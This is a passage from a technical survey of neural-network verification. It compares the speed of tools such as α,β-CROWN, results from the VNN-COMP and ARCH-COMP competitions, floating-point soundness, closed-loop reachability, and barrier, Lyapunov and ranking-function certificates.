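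The verifier that grew out of this work, α,β-CROWN, can settle such cases by bound propagation. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for multipliers that restore the dropped conditions. When the first neuron is off and the second is on, the output is 0 − x, and bound propagation can only show that this is at least −1. But the first neuron is off only if x is negative, so adding βx, for any β of at least 0, lowers the expression. Any lower bound on −x + βx is therefore also a lower bound on the output. With β = 1 the sum is 0, which settles the case. The verifier tunes the multipliers and slopes together by gradient descent, so most of the search can stay on the GPU. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds, and uses a conventional optimiser for some small networks.

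The same program accepts any function built from supported operations, so an engineer can combine the policy, a model of the environment and a stability or safety condition into one function and bound its output.

### How much of the speed-up came from parallel hardware

In 2020, Xu and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 44 times over BaBSR, an earlier solver that bounded its cases one by one with linear programs. They tested three image classifiers with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLU neurons and sorted the questions about the smallest, called Base, by difficulty. Each question had a time limit of one hour. They also tested their two improvements, batching and better limits, separately. The middle columns of the table give speed-ups over BaBSR. The last column divides the full speed-up by the speed-up from better limits alone.

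| Questions | BaBSR, average time | Batching only | Better limits only | Both | Gain from adding batching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 s | 0.89 | 5.6 | 44 | 7.9 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s | 0.91 | 3.7 | 32 | 8.6 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s | 0.95 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Wide | 3,326 s | 0.96 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| Deep | 2,855 s | 0.95 | 9.9 | 35 | 3.5 |

Batching without tighter bounds was slower than the old solver. Bounds from fixed slopes settle so few cases that the GPU mostly produces more cases to split. With tighter bounds, batching made the search another two to nine times faster. This speedup is far smaller than the batch size of 200 or 400, partly because a GPU that bounds one case at a time already spreads the matrix arithmetic over many cores. The one-hour timeout also hides some of the gain on harder questions, because a run that would have taken a day counts as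 an hour.

On the easy questions, the GPU verifier made up for its weaker bounds by processing branches almost 200 times as fast as BaBSR. It explored 2,589 branches on average, at more than 200 per second, while BaBSR explored 585, at about one per second. The GPU verifier needed over four times as many branches because bound propagation leaves out conditions that BaBSR's linear programs take into account.

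Some of this speed came from replacing linear programs with matrix products, which helps even without parallel hardware. When Xu and colleagues ran their program on a single CPU core, it was still much faster than BaBSR. Adding CPU cores increased the speed less than proportionally, and even eight cores were much slower than the GPU.

### Splitting one question across CPU cores

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, used many CPU cores instead of a GPU. Their method, split-and-conquer, divides a question into pieces and gives each core one piece and a time limit. If a core runs out of time, it splits its piece into four smaller ones, which return to the queue with a time limit 1.5 times as long. The time spent on an unfinished piece is wasted, but Wu and colleagues prove that only a minority of attempts fail. In a completed proof,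 fewer than a quarter can have failed, because each failure creates four new pieces.

The pieces also need to be about equally hard. Suppose that one split gives pieces that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives pieces that take 150 and 160 seconds. The total work is 310 seconds either way, but two cores finish in 300 seconds after the uneven split and in 160 after the even one. To find even splits, Wu and colleagues compute a number they call polarity for each undecided neuron,

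(l + u)/(u − l),

and choose a neuron for which it is close to 0. In the speed network above, the polarity is 0.5 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. The rule picks the second, whose split completed the proof. Splitting the first would have settled neither case, unless the verifier had also narrowed the range of x.

Eight cores can solve fewer verification queries than one if the queries are split badly. Wu and colleagues ran 300 queries on networks that classify handwritten digits, with a one-hour limit for each. One core solved 151. Eight cores solved 203 when they split on neurons, but only 97 when they split on input ranges. These networks have 784 inputs, one per pixel, and narrowing one pixel's range fixes the state of very few neurons. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, eight cores solved 175 of 180 queries by splitting on input ranges and 170 by splitting on neurons,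 compared with 141 for one core.

Wu and colleagues tested how far the method scales on five of the hardest ACAS Xu proofs that four cores could finish within two hours. They ran the proofs on between 4 and 1,000 rented cloud workers. The time fell steadily up to just over a hundred workers, then levelled off. By then the proofs took only a few minutes, which left too little work to occupy a thousand workers. Perfect scaling from four workers to a hundred would cut two hours to about five minutes. Harder questions might keep more workers busy, but these five proofs can't show whether they would.

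### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The best evidence on current tools comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal price. A team can choose 64 virtual processors without a GPU, 32 with a 24-gigabyte A10G GPU, or 8 with a 16-gigabyte V100. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. It gets no extra points for speed if it finishes within the time limit, which is 20 seconds for some questions and several minutes for others.

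*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT, which ran without a GPU, third. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on the 3,373 questions of the main track. That year the top eight tools, including PyRAT, all ran on GPU machines. The table shows the top four tools and two that ran without a GPU.

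| Tool | GPU | Questions solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | yes | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | yes | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | yes | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | yes | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | no | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | no | 1,378 (41%) | 683 | 695 | 58 |

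SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It still solved 46% of the questions, so almost half need neither branch and bound nor a GPU. Most of its successes are counterexamples, though, and it completed only about a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. The programs differ in both algorithms and hardware, so the table can't show how α,β-CROWN would have done on 64 processors.

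The overall shares also depend on which questions the organisers included. Nearly a third of them, 1,080, concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the top two tools solved all of those. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91%. It solved far fewer questions on some other sets:

- 123 of 200 on small vision transformers, which classify images;
- 160 of 200 on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters;
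- 38 of 60 on networks trained to be easy to verify, where the organisers had deliberately included questions that earlier runs failed to answer.

An earlier trial for that last set ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about the same six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 5% of the questions overall, and on 14% for the network with the most timeouts.

When researchers introduced the questions about the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds, many in about two seconds. Better algorithms and faster hardware both contributed, but nobody has measured how much each did.

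Most of the wrong answers have ordinary causes, such as a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples printed by another entry, Agate, and earned it 955 penalties. α,β-CROWN's single error came on a set of questions that its own developers had designed to expose false proofs by hiding counterexamples that standard searches miss. On other sets, a false proof can go unnoticed because the organisers usually learn of one only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, of which α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The designers of that set had removed most questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The competition results don't show whether its perfect score reflects a real advance or an undetected error.

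### From benchmark networks to deployed models

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties tested on it. Each concerns small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers were much harder to verify, though they have at most 76,000 parameters.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many neurons the input range leaves undecided. Even a large network can have few such neurons if the image changes only slightly. Attention adds products and exponentials, which are harder to bound tightly with straight lines than a ReLU is. Training also matters, since some methods deliberately keep the bounds tight.

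Deployed models are much larger. OpenVLA, a robot policy published in 2024, turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements and has about 7 billion parameters. That is 50 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 90,000 times as many as the largest transformer in the vision-transformer set. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. Memory alone rules out the usual batches for models this large. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 of the A10G's 24 gigabytes before the verifier stores any bounds.

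The kind of question matters more than the size of the network. A proof that one photograph keeps its label under tiny changes is useful against an attacker who alters pixels, but it doesn't establish that a robot stops for every pedestrian, because no one can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Current verifiers are strongest on controllers with a few numerical inputs, where an engineer can write down the complete set of inputs. The ACAS Xu questions are all of this kind. Another set in the competition concerns an aircraft taxiing controller joined to a network that generates its camera images. The combined network has about 200,000 parameters but only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 questions. That proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but a real camera might record different ones.

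### Rounding errors and false proofs

Bound propagation assumes exact real numbers, but GPUs usually calculate with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Rounding could therefore turn a true lower bound of −0.0000001 into a computed bound of 0 and produce a false proof. The result of a sum can also depend on the order of the additions, which parallel hardware can change. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216 in 32-bit arithmetic, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

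The network that runs on the robot also rounds numbers. Suppose that a network computes ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 for x between 0 and 1. With real numbers the output is x, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it is always 0. A proof that the output equals x would be correct for the real-number network but false for the deployed one. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a dishonest supplier could build one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists the mismatch between real numbers in verification and floating-point numbers in training among the field's basic problems. It argues that verifiers should check the actual programs, or that developers should extend the guarantee to those programs.

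The competition has faced the same difficulty. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input slightly outside the allowed range, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers recompute the output with one fixed program and still do not penalise a tool for an output error of up to 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because their reference program also rounds.

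With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the computed range always contains the true one despite rounding errors. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for its CPU mode but not for its GPU mode. The competition does not measure how much outward rounding slows verification, but a simple count gives a rough estimate. Each coefficient becomes a pair of numbers, which roughly doubles the arithmetic and memory and so halves the batch size. The standard GPU libraries for matrix multiplication round to the nearest number, so developers also have to write their own routines and lose some of the libraries' speed.

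A faster option is to calculate normally and then subtract a safety margin. For a sum of 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about 0.006% of the sum of the products' absolute values. Computing these sums of absolute values roughly doubles the number of matrix products. The margins add up from layer to layer, so a property that holds only narrowly may no longer be verified. Covering the deployed network's rounding as well requires a further margin for every operation it performs.

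Checkable proofs address errors in the verifier more broadly, including programming mistakes. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that can record its search as a tree. For the case at the end of each branch, it stores multipliers that combine the case's inequalities into an impossible one. In the contradictory case discussed earlier, adding x < 0 and −x ≤ 0 gives 0 < 0. A separate checker, much simpler than the verifier, only has to multiply, add and confirm the contradiction, and it can use exact fractions. Such checking matters more as AI writes more of the software. Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and few people will have read all of its code.

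Recording proofs slows verification. In 2024 it did not yet work with Marabou's parallel mode, so users had to choose between a checkable proof and the use of many cores. Proofs can also be large. A search with 50,000 settled cases on a network of 3,172 neurons would produce about 1.3 gigabytes if each case needed one 8-byte number per neuron. Checking is easy to divide among processors because each case can be checked independently. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so relying on its fastest results still requires trusting the programs.

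A verifier could search on the GPU in ordinary arithmetic and save the final cases with their slopes and multipliers. A slower program would then bound only those cases, with outward rounding. It would not have to repeat the gradient steps or revisit the cases that the search later split. If the search took ten gradient steps per case and there were about as many split cases as final ones, the check would need roughly a twentieth as many bounding passes as the search. Even if each pass took ten times as long, the whole job would take only about 50% longer than the search alone.

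## Measured speed in following a closed loop through time

A proof about one decision covers only one step of a run. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute, and each one changes what the robot observes next. A verifier therefore has to account for every way that errors, disturbances and decisions can combine over the whole run.

Reachability analysis follows a closed loop through time using sets of states. It starts from all possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the loop could be in one step later, and repeats from that set. If none of the sets contains a collision, no run can collide within the horizon, which is the number of steps covered. In the simplest version, which Li and colleagues describe for α,β-CROWN, the verifier bounds the next state over a box of current states and uses those bounds as the next box.

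The set for step 50 depends on the set for step 49, so the depth grows in proportion to the horizon. More processors can shorten each step, but they can't start step 50 before step 49 is finished. Repeated squaring could avoid this chain in principle. The verifier would divide the whole state space into cells, find the successors of every cell at once, and repeatedly square the resulting table. But it would have to process every cell, including those the robot never visits, which would take the enormous number of operations described earlier.

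### How errors build up

Suppose a robot on a straight track has to stop at a dock at position 0. A wall is 1 metre behind the dock, at −1. At each step the policy moves the robot half the remaining distance, so from position x it moves to x − x/2. The robot starts between 9 and 11 metres from the dock.

A simple verifier first bounds the policy's output and then subtracts it from the position. If the position ranges from a to b, the new range is a − b/2 to b − a/2.

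| Step | True positions (m) | Computed positions (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| 1 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 to 2.75 | 0.25 to 4.75 |
| 3 | 1.13 to 1.38 | −2.13 to 4.63 |
| 4 | 0.56 to 0.69 | −4.44 to 5.69 |

The computed minimum of 3.5 metres after one step pairs a starting position of 9 metres with the action for a robot that starts at 11. No real robot does this, but the verifier has to allow for it in the next step. The true range halves in width at every step, while the computed range grows by half. By step 3 the computed range includes the wall, so the verifier can't prove that the robot is safe.

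Splitting the initial range helps because a narrower range produces a smaller error. One piece is enough to prove safety for 2 steps, 10 pieces for 6 steps, 100 for 11 and 1,000 for 17. The pieces are independent, so a thousand processors can follow a thousand pieces in the time one processor needs for one piece. But the error grows exponentially with the horizon, and so does the number of pieces needed. Even a million pieces are enough for only 34 steps. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For example, dividing each of four variables into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces.

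A better remedy is to track how the action depends on the position. If the verifier keeps the action as x/2, it can simplify x − x/2 to x/2 and get the exact answer with a single piece. Practical tools do this approximately, for example with a Taylor model, which describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus a small interval for the error. Real networks and physics don't simplify so neatly, so each step adds some error that carries into later steps.

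### Unrolling the steps into one problem

Bounded model checking avoids intermediate sets. It copies the system's constraints once for each step, as described earlier, and hands the whole problem to a solver. For a ReLU network in a piecewise-linear environment, this is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A neuron with an input z between l and u, an output y and an on/off variable δ contributes four inequalities:

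y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, y must equal z, and if δ is 0, y must be 0. The encoding is exact, so no error builds up from step to step.

The temporal formula becomes a combination of conditions on individual steps. If pᵢ means that p holds at step i, then over a horizon of k steps:

- F p becomes p₀ or p₁ or … or pₖ.
- G p becomes p₀ and p₁ and … and pₖ.
- p U q becomes q₀, or (p₀ and q₁), or (p₀ and p₁ and q₂), and so on.

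To prove the formula, the verifier adds its negation and uses the solver to search for a solution. For "the robot reaches the dock within three steps", the solver searches for a run in which the robot is away from the dock at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. If no such run exists, the property holds.

The solver can give different on/off combinations to different processors, and it may fix a neuron at step 50 before one at step 1. Unlike reachability analysis, it therefore doesn't have to work through the steps in order. However, each combination needs a linear program that spans the whole horizon.

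When the environment has only a few choices at each step, the work can also be divided by sequence of choices. In one aircraft benchmark, a network advises a pilot once a second, and the pilot picks one of up to three accelerations. Ten steps give up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, each of which produces a separate program. In 2020, Michael Akintunde and colleagues described parallel algorithms for such systems, for policies without memory. Most later results on this benchmark cover a much easier problem, in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

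### Properties without a time limit

Unrolling covers a fixed number of steps, but G ¬collision and F dock have no time limit. No algorithm can decide every unbounded property of these systems. Hosseini and colleagues combine three methods that each settle some cases.

The first is simple unrolling, which can prove F p if every run reaches p within the horizon. It can also refute G p by finding a run that violates it.

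The second method looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without ever having satisfied p. Both the environment and the policy's memory must return to exactly the same values. Repeating the loop forever then gives an infinite run that violates F p. Hosseini and colleagues' pseudocode tests a weaker condition, which is whether the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap. For example, a robot that starts at position 0 or 1 and moves 1 metre to the right at every step can be at position 1 at step 0 on one run and at step 1 on another, but no run ever repeats a position. If the program follows this pseudocode, some of the violations it reports could be false. Requiring the two states to lie on the same run would fix this.

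The third method proves G p with an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no step can leave. If p holds throughout the set, it holds forever. Hosseini and colleagues look for invariants in two ways. One collects reachable states until a step adds nothing new. This never finishes for the docking robot, which keeps reaching new positions as it gets closer to the dock. The other starts from every state in the model and applies the step repeatedly until p holds in all the states that are left. Suppose the track is 20 metres long and the property is that the robot is never more than 12 metres from the dock. After one step from anywhere on the track, the robot is within 10 metres of the dock. The initial range, 9 to 11 metres, is also within the limit, so the proof is complete.

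For all three methods, the program first tries to bound the states step by step, which is fast but suffers from accumulated error. In one of their examples, a recurrent network's memory z starts at 0 and changes according to

z′ = ReLU(z + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)),

with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The second inner term is never smaller than the first, so z always stays at 0. Interval bounds miss this relation and allow z to grow by 1 at every step. When the bounds are too loose, the program turns to an MILP solver, but the bounds still help. In this example they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so that neuron is always on and the solver has one fewer choice at every step.

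### Where the speed-up came from

Hosseini and colleagues tested recurrent policies with 10 to 64 recurrent neurons on standard reinforcement-learning tasks. They replaced the nonlinear functions in the physics with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proofs cover the approximate environments. Each query had a time limit of 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours.

One task requires a cart to keep a pole balanced forever, with the pole's angle within one of four limits. The program took under three seconds per limit to show that a policy with 16 neurons fails, and 5 to 12 seconds to prove that a policy with two layers of 16 neurons succeeds. A policy with one layer of 32 neurons was much harder to verify, and the times were erratic. The program took 41 seconds on the tightest limit and timed out on two looser ones, even though a proof for the tightest limit covers all the others.

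Proving that a pendulum eventually swings upright took longer. With a policy of 20 neurons and a search depth of 20 steps, the four queries took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. With two layers of 10 neurons each, three of the four timed out.

The best comparison of speed uses a simulated lunar lander. Its policy has two layers of 32 recurrent neurons, and the property to verify is that the lander tilts by less than a given angle after a given number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues compared their program with two other methods. A 2019 method by Akintunde and colleagues turns the recurrent network into one large network without memory, and a 2023 method by Hosseini and Lomuscio encodes the recurrent network directly as an MILP. The table gives the times for a tilt limit of 6 degrees.

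| Steps | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 7 | timed out | 148 s | 101 s |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The 2025 method is over a hundred times faster than the 2023 method on the shortest horizons, where bounds alone are enough to decide the result. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain on longer horizons as around an order of magnitude, but their figures for ten steps show a gain of about fourfold for each of the three angle limits they tried. That is smaller than the earlier gain at five steps, where the 2023 method was about a hundred times faster than the 2019 method.

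None of these gains came from hardware, because all three methods ran on the same workstation with a 16-core processor. The workstation also had a powerful GPU, but the verification program used the commercial optimiser Gurobi and NumPy, a numerical library that runs on the CPU. Hosseini and colleagues did not vary the number of cores, so their experiments can't show how well the method scales with more cores.

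As the horizon increased from five to ten steps, the 2025 method's running time grew by 50 to 60% per step. If that growth continued, a computer a thousand times as fast would extend the horizon by only about 15 steps. In a separate test with two and four robots, the time also grew almost exponentially with the horizon.

### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify closed loops in continuous time. Differential equations describe the environment, and in most benchmarks a neural network updates its action at fixed intervals. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on twelve benchmarks. CORA and JuliaReach track sets of states on the CPU. CROWN-Reach can bound the network on a GPU but tracks the environment on the CPU, and immrax can run entirely on a GPU.

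The competition shows how much the tools rely on splitting. The table gives the time for each proof, with the number of initial pieces in brackets where the tool's developers report it. The only processor listed for the competition's server is a 64-core CPU, so these times don't measure the benefit of a GPU.

| Benchmark | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
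| Cart on a spring, ReLU policy | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12) | 66 s (240) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | 20 | no proof | 67 s (225) | 825 s (72) |
| Navigation, standard training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s (640) | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s (25) | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | no proof |

Extra cores would clearly help in some of these cases. JuliaReach followed its 240 pieces for the cart one after another, at about 0.3 seconds each. If the pieces are equally hard, 64 cores could finish them in four rounds, or a little over a second. The 72 pieces for the double pendulum would need two rounds of about 11 seconds each, compared with almost 14 minutes in the competition.

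On the quadrotor, however, representing the sets better saved far more time than splitting them in parallel. CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour to follow 1,024 pieces in parallel, while CORA finished in 33 seconds using polynomial zonotopes, sets that keep track of polynomial relations between the variables. CORA still needed splitting for the navigation policy with standard training, and it couldn't verify the double pendulum.

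Training can make an even larger difference. Both navigation policies have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but CORA verified one about 180 times as fast as the other. The policy that was faster to verify had been trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, so that small differences in the input would affect its actions less.

Software improvements also continue to reduce running times. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its libraries for Taylor models, and on the same server and benchmarks as in 2025, its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on the cart and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. Two years earlier, the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) had noted that returning tools ran up to ten times faster.

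Long horizons remain difficult. In one benchmark, a network has to bring a pole to rest within 8 seconds and hold it there for 2 more. It acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 decisions. CORA could prove this only when the range of each of the four initial variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. No tool proved the full version. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the computed sets too loose. A spacecraft-docking benchmark has also remained unsolved, which they attribute to its curved speed limit.

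The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can handle in a single step. Small networks don't necessarily make a long proof easy, because the environment and the network's repeated interaction with it also produce errors.

Finding a violation is usually much faster than proving safety. The double-pendulum policy labelled "more robust" violates its specification, which JuliaReach showed in 0.4 seconds by following the trajectory from one starting point with guaranteed error bounds. This kind of search is easy to parallelise because each starting point can be checked independently.

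### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure and stores a number for every state instead of describing a set. Let l(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest failure, with a negative sign if s is itself a failure. The value Vₜ(s) is the smallest distance that the worst disturbances can cause between time t and the end of the horizon, starting from s. In discrete time, with s′ as the next state under the fixed policy,

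Vₜ(s) = min( l(s), min over d of Vₜ₊₁(s′) ).

At the end of the horizon, V equals l. If V₀(s) is positive, every run from s is safe. The continuous-time version replaces this rule with a differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid of states. A GPU can update all the grid points in parallel, but it must compute the time steps in order.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply this method to learned controllers that receive inaccurate estimates of their own position. At each grid point, they use α,β-CROWN to find every action the network could take given the possible errors. They then solve the equation for the worst case.

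In one example, a network trained to imitate a conventional planner steers a rover around obstacles in the dark. The grid has 100 points along each of four dimensions (two position coordinates, heading and time), or 100 million points in total. Bounding the network took about 30 minutes on an NVIDIA 5090 GPU, or roughly 55,000 points per second, and solving the equation took about 20 seconds. Bounding therefore took nearly 99% of the running time, and more GPUs could share that work because the bounds don't depend on one another.

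Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV, a tool that follows sets of states. NNV's algorithm is easy to divide among CPU cores, according to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons steered a rover past one obstacle. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 CPU cores, and the grid method took 27 seconds on one GPU. NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because error accumulates as it did in the track example. The time difference is harder to interpret because both the algorithm and the hardware differed.

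The first of the grid's two important limits is memory. At 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, four state variables need 0.4 gigabytes, five need 40 and six need 4,000. The 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so it can hold a grid of at most four variables at this resolution. The competition's quadrotor has twelve state variables, which would require 10²⁴ grid points.

The second limit is that a standard grid solver estimates slopes from neighbouring points without calculating a guaranteed bound on the resulting error. So a state close to the computed boundary could be on the wrong side of it, even though the action bounds from α,β-CROWN are conservative. A strict proof would also have to bound the solver's error.

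A neural network can replace the grid, which avoids storing a value for every point. But training only approximates V, so a positive output doesn't prove safety. A verifier would have to check conditions on the learned function across the whole region.

### Controllers that use camera images

To follow a camera-based policy, a verifier also needs a model of the images the policy will receive. One solution, used in the taxiing benchmark described earlier, is to put an image generator in front of the policy. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for driving. They train a network to compress road images into a few numbers and reconstruct them, then join the reconstructing half to the controller. α,β-CROWN can then check, for example, that every image generated from the "turn left"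 region leads to a left turn.

Their specifications use the temporal operator G, but each check covers a single decision and does not model how the car moves afterwards. The checks therefore provide no evidence about verification speed over longer horizons. Earlier work by Katz and colleagues combined an image generator with a model of the vehicle's motion.

Lin and colleagues model only the errors that the images cause. In another of their examples, a network estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula steers the aircraft. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and chose limits that covered a given share of them. The calculations allow the errors to take the worst possible values within those limits at every moment. Each calculation covered 20 seconds of taxiing on a grid of about a million points and took at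 most two seconds on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti GPU.

This speed made it practical to test many versions of the steering formula. The original version kept the aircraft on the runway for error limits covering up to 99.68% of the test errors. At 99.7%, the aircraft could leave the runway, but other versions stayed safe.

The guarantee applies only while the errors stay within their limits. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and each independently has a 0.32% chance of producing an error outside those limits. Over 20 seconds, the chance of at least one such error is 47%. A single bad estimate would not necessarily send the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

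## Measured speed in checking certificates

Following a closed loop through time gets harder with every step because errors build up, and each step has to wait for the one before it. A certificate avoids both problems. It is a function that assigns each state a number, with a condition on how that number may change in a single step. If the condition holds everywhere in a region, a short argument extends it to every run that starts there, however long. The verifier only has to check single steps, and it can check different parts of the region at the same time.

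### Barrier functions

A barrier function h proves safety. Under the fixed policy, it has to meet three conditions:

- h(s) ≥ 0 at every initial state.
- h(s) < 0 at every collision.
- If h(s) ≥ 0, then h(s′) ≥ 0 at every possible next state s′.

Every run starts with h ≥ 0, and the third condition ensures that if h ≥ 0 at one step, it is also at the next. Since h is negative at every collision, no run reaches a collision. The states with h ≥ 0 form an inductive invariant, the kind of set that Hosseini and colleagues searched for.

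The docking robot on its straight track shows how much this can save. It starts between 9 and 11 metres from the dock, halves its distance at every step, and must not hit the wall at −1. The function

h(x) = (x + 0.5)(11 − x)

is non-negative exactly when x lies between −0.5 and 11, so it meets the first two conditions. For the third, a verifier can cut this range into 23 cells, each half a metre wide. Even the crude verifier that lost track of the robot after three steps can handle these. For the cell from a to a + 0.5, it computes next positions from a/2 − 0.25 to a/2 + 0.5, which never leave the range. So 23 independent checks prove that the robot never hits the wall. When the same verifier followed the robot through time, a million pieces covered only 34 steps.

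In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition becomes a limit on how fast h may fall. In their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues allow h to fall at a rate of at most c·h, for some constant c, so the limit shrinks as h does. This keeps h at or above h₀e^(−ct), where h₀ is its starting value, so h never becomes negative.

### Lyapunov functions

A robot that never moves is safe but useless. To prove that a policy reaches its goal, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. V is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

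V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s).

After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero. If V is continuous and the run stays in a bounded region, the state approaches the goal. For the docking robot, V(x) = x² works, because halving x cuts V by 75%.

The condition usually holds only in some region around the goal, and a run might leave that region. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) deal with this by choosing a box around the goal and a threshold ρ. They require that, at every state s in the box, either V(s) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the fraction κ and the next state is still in the box. A run that starts in the box with V below ρ is therefore still in the box with V below ρ after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step.

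Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then certified only the largest set of the form V < constant that fits inside it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a point moves 10% closer to the goal at each step, the box is square, and V is the squared distance to the goal. Their condition certifies the whole square, whereas the older approach certifies only the disc inside it, which is 79% of the area. The difference grows quickly with dimension, because a ball fills only 8% of the smallest box around it in six dimensions and 0.03% in twelve.

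### Ranking functions for temporal formulas

In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes certificates for a much wider range of properties. Each needs a proof rule, which lists the conditions a function must meet to establish the property, and a function that meets them.

In the product of the system and the Büchi automaton for an LTL formula's negation, a violation is a run that visits marked automaton states infinitely often. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, rule this out with a ranking function R, which gives a number to each pair of a system state s and an automaton state q. On every transition from (s, q) to (s′, q′),

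- R(s, q) ≥ R(s′, q′), and
- R(s, q) > R(s′, q′) if q is marked.

Each visit to a marked state lowers the rank, and nothing raises it. If the ranks are whole numbers from 0 upwards, they can fall only finitely often, so no run can visit marked states infinitely often.

The toy robot in the corridor satisfies GF dock if nobody blocks it. The automaton for the negation stays in its marked state only while the robot is away from the dock, so the rank can count the steps until the robot gets back:

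| Robot's state | Rank in the marked automaton state |
|---|---|
| (1,2) | 4 |
| (2,2) | 3 |
| (2,1) | 2 |
| (1,1) | 1 |
| (0,1) and (0,2) | 0 |

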